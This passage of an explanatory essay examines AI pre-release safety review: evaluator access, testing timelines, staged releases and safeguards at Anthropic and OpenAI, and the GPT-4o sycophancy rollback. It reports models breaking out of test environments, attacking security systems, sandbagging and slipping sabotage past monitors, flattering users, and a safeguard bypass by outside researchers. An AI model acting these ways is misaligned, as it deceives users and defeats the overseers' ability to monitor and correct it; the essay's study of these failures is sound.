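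Anthropic's conditions bar evaluators from holding shares in the company, which addresses financial conflicts of interest but not friendships. Nobody has shown that METR softened a finding, and the flaws it reported in Anthropic's monitoring are some evidence that it doesn't go easy on the company. Revocable access is a more serious problem, because even a completely independent evaluator can't report on a system after losing access to it. Amodei's outline would require every frontier company to host evaluators, which would remove the power to revoke access and the advantage that secretive rivals now have. The social ties would probably remain, because the field is so small.

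Even generous access doesn't guarantee useful evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. A few weeks at a company may be enough to find a broken monitor but not to establish that a model has no hidden aims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo Research's complaint that OpenAI narrowed the four-month pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. Apollo can at least say publicly what it couldn't examine, so that readers don't take an inconclusive report as reassurance.

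## What changes when review is left until public release?

Just before release, reviewers can test a model together with the tools, instructions and filters that customers will get. If they find a problem, the company can often change a filter or restrict access within days. But by then the company usually has a launch date, and outside testers often get only a week or two.

### Testing the finished system

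Some abilities are found only when someone tests the finished model. Before launching Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic asked it to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained its models for this task, yet they beat specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A reviewer at the planning stage would have had little reason to look for this ability.

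Late tests can also draw on the latest failures. After one of its research models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from that evaluation into a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Reviewers can use these comparisons to judge whether the new model behaves better than the one customers already have, but not whether it is safe enough.

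Access controls also let a company give vaccine researchers help that it refuses everyone else, which it can't do if it has removed the biology from the training data.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners because it thought no existing safeguards were strong enough for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version of this class of model followed less than three months later. On 9 June, Anthropic released one model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went to partners who defend important software.

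Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and most of those sessions were probably harmless. If one session in 10,000 is a real attack and the classifiers flag 500 of the 10,000, at least 499 of the flags are false alarms. Giving a slightly worse answer in those 499 sessions is acceptable, but banning the users wouldn't be.

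Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who found a small gap would usually get only harmless material through it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and describes it as much larger than in any earlier launch.

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who was running a script to see when this would take effect, lost access at 6:59 pm Pacific time the same day (Willison, 2026).

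Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. It has an obvious interest in that view, though it says US government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

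Anthropic has also loosened safeguards after release. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to the older model. By 7 August, Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5 also launched with hidden limits on its use for AI research, but Anthropic backed down a day later, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A policy reviewer could probably have predicted that reaction before launch.

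Anthropic kept the same arrangement in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described one model with two sets of safeguards. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Separate programmes let a company match access to need. When Anthropic planned its first access programme for biologists in June, it intended to remove the biology safeguards for them but keep the cyber ones. The approach still depends on the company trusting the right people, and a verified laboratory can have a dishonest employee.

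### Astra's staged release

OpenAI took more precautions with Astra because it had rated the model Critical for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, after delays to strengthen the safeguards. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days". At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

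OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds filters outside the model. For accounts it considers high-risk, it also makes the model refuse more kinds of request and looks for patterns across conversations.

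Another monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for misbehaviour by the model itself whenever customers use the model with tools, and stops anything that seems unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the developer interface stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

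### How long outside testers get

In 2025 and 2026, outside testers usually had between a few days and three weeks to test a model before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing times that companies and testers have published. The list is only a rough guide, because an AI model did most of the research, with some checks by hand, and many models have no published figure.

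| Model | Released | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
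| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

The EU's Code of Practice says at least 20 business days of evaluation is appropriate for most testing methods and serious risks. None of these evaluations lasted that long. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, about 20 business days, but did its testing in three weeks.

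OpenAI used to give testers more time before release. It began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before the model's release in March 2023, and some testers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. At least one earlier test was also short, as METR had o1-preview for only six days in September 2024.

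Automation helps testers much less when they need to design a new experiment than when they already know what to measure. Apollo Research needed to design new experiments for Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, ahead of a launch on 5 February. It expected the experiments to take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model anyway. A tester who runs out of time therefore doesn't delay a launch unless the company has agreed to wait.

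Companies also choose who gets to test. Anthropic gave similar US organisations access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026, but not the UK's AISI, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* adds that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident in AISI's testing, which the company attributed partly to failures in security controls. But AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5, and it isn't clear why Mythos 5.1 was treated differently.

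Even brief outside tests can find problems. More than 1,000 hours of work in a public bug-hunting programme had produced no general method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but AISI made progress towards one in what Anthropic calls a brief initial testing window. Anthropic also reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

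### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. More time might not have helped, because OpenAI's tests didn't measure the problem with the update and OpenAI gave too little weight to the people who sensed that something was wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). People often like answers that agree with them, so their feedback probably made the problem worse.

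The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests of ability and behaviour. The company then ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the update with those of people using the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and OpenAI was researching related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

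OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each new model before launch. Some said the new version felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it launched the model because users had responded well.

The A/B test was especially weak evidence here because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had partly trained the update to win. A model that flatters people will do well in both the training and the test.

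OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a great many people could have used the flawed version. That version had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, and OpenAI acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health.

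OpenAI then changed its launch review. It decided that problems such as deception, unreliable answers or a bad personality should be able to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, because it hadn't proactively announced this one.

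Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* considers OpenAI's release of the update premature and contrasts it with the company's promises of rigorous measurement. That criticism seems fair, even though OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. A reviewer who looked at the rewards before training could have asked what a model learns when users' approval counts for more. But the flaw seems to have come from a combination of changes, so OpenAI would still have needed to test for sycophancy late in development.

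### Launch pressure

Reviewers who join at the end may have to ask to delay a release that many colleagues have spent months working towards. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. These staff struggled to get attention in workplaces organised around product launches. Companies rewarded progress on measurable goals, and ethical problems are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships these staff relied on, and those who raised concerns took a personal risk.

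The study is now partly out of date, because leading AI companies have since adopted formal safety reviews before launch. But a formal review doesn't remove the pressure to launch on time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Harm also remained hard to measure. For example, with its GPT-4o update, OpenAI trusted good metrics over its testers' unease.

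Safeguards can stay strong even when a developer is in a hurry to launch. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also accepted overly broad filters so that it could release the model sooner. Much of the burden of the hurry therefore fell on users with harmless questions, which is much better than having it fall on the victims of an attack. But this approach works only for dangers that a filter can recognise. Hacking requests are easier to pick out than excessive agreement, which may look fine in any single answer.

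### What only use can reveal

Some problems are too rare for pre-release tests to find reliably. Suppose a model gives seriously harmful advice once in every 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a single case. If 500 million people then have one conversation each, there will be about 5,000 cases. Releasing the model to 1% of users first would reduce that to about 50, which is still enough to notice if someone is checking for harmful advice. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, but it mostly measured whether people liked the answers.

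People also change how they use a product, so a test designed around last year's use can easily miss what matters to current users. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

Attackers can also split a harmful job into many requests that each look innocent, and a filter that checks them one at a time may miss the attack. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, and searches it for such patterns and for new ways of bypassing the safeguards. This reduces customers' privacy, though Anthropic promises not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looks at it.

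Once a company finds a bypass, it has to decide how urgently to respond. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a common scale for rating bypasses. The ratings depend on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it needs, and how easily someone else could find it. The bypass Amazon found would probably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. If the government had already accepted such a scale in June, it might not have imposed the controls that took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks.

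### Publishing the weights

Hardly any of these corrections are available once a company has published a model's weights, because it can't withdraw the model, see who is using it, or make anyone install a fix. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.ai, adds that people can unintentionally weaken the safeguards by training the model further, even on harmless data. If many businesses build on the same model, they may all inherit the same flaw. The framework therefore calls for more cautious thresholds for an open release than for a hosted model with the same abilities.

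Reviewers of an open model also have to test how dangerous someone else could make it, because users can strip out its refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes such a test, done before the release of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI rated below its High threshold in both areas. The test was sensible, but it shows only what skilled people could do with the methods of 2025. Someone may get more out of the same weights later, and OpenAI can't take them back.

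Publishing weights also has safety benefits. Independent researchers can study the model's internals and keep looking for flaws for years, without asking the company for access or working to its launch date. The largest models also take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so according to the framework, the risk of misuse is likely to come mainly from well-resourced groups. A developer can get some of the advantages of both approaches by hosting a model first and publishing the weights after a few months if nothing serious has emerged. The wait frustrates people who want the weights immediately, but it gives reviewers evidence from real use while they can still decide against publishing.

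### Which risks suit a release gate

For a hosted model, a release gate works best against harm that starts with a customer's request. If the model could help a novice make a pathogen, the company can filter its answers, check the credentials of scientists who need fuller answers, and adjust both later. The gate is also a good place to catch problems that can only be tested for once the whole product is built, such as an agent that can delete a customer's files too easily.

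A review held only at public release can't prevent theft of the weights, misuse by staff or harm from internal use before then. Release is also a bad time to first ask whether the company was allowed to use its training data, because the reviewer may have to recommend discarding a finished model.

Misbehaviour that a model can hide is harder still to deal with. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI found that the model had more control than Sol over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI released it with extra monitoring and pointed out that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The late review found this weakness, but making the model's reasoning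 easier to monitor again would probably require changes to its training, which OpenAI could not make in the last few days before a launch.
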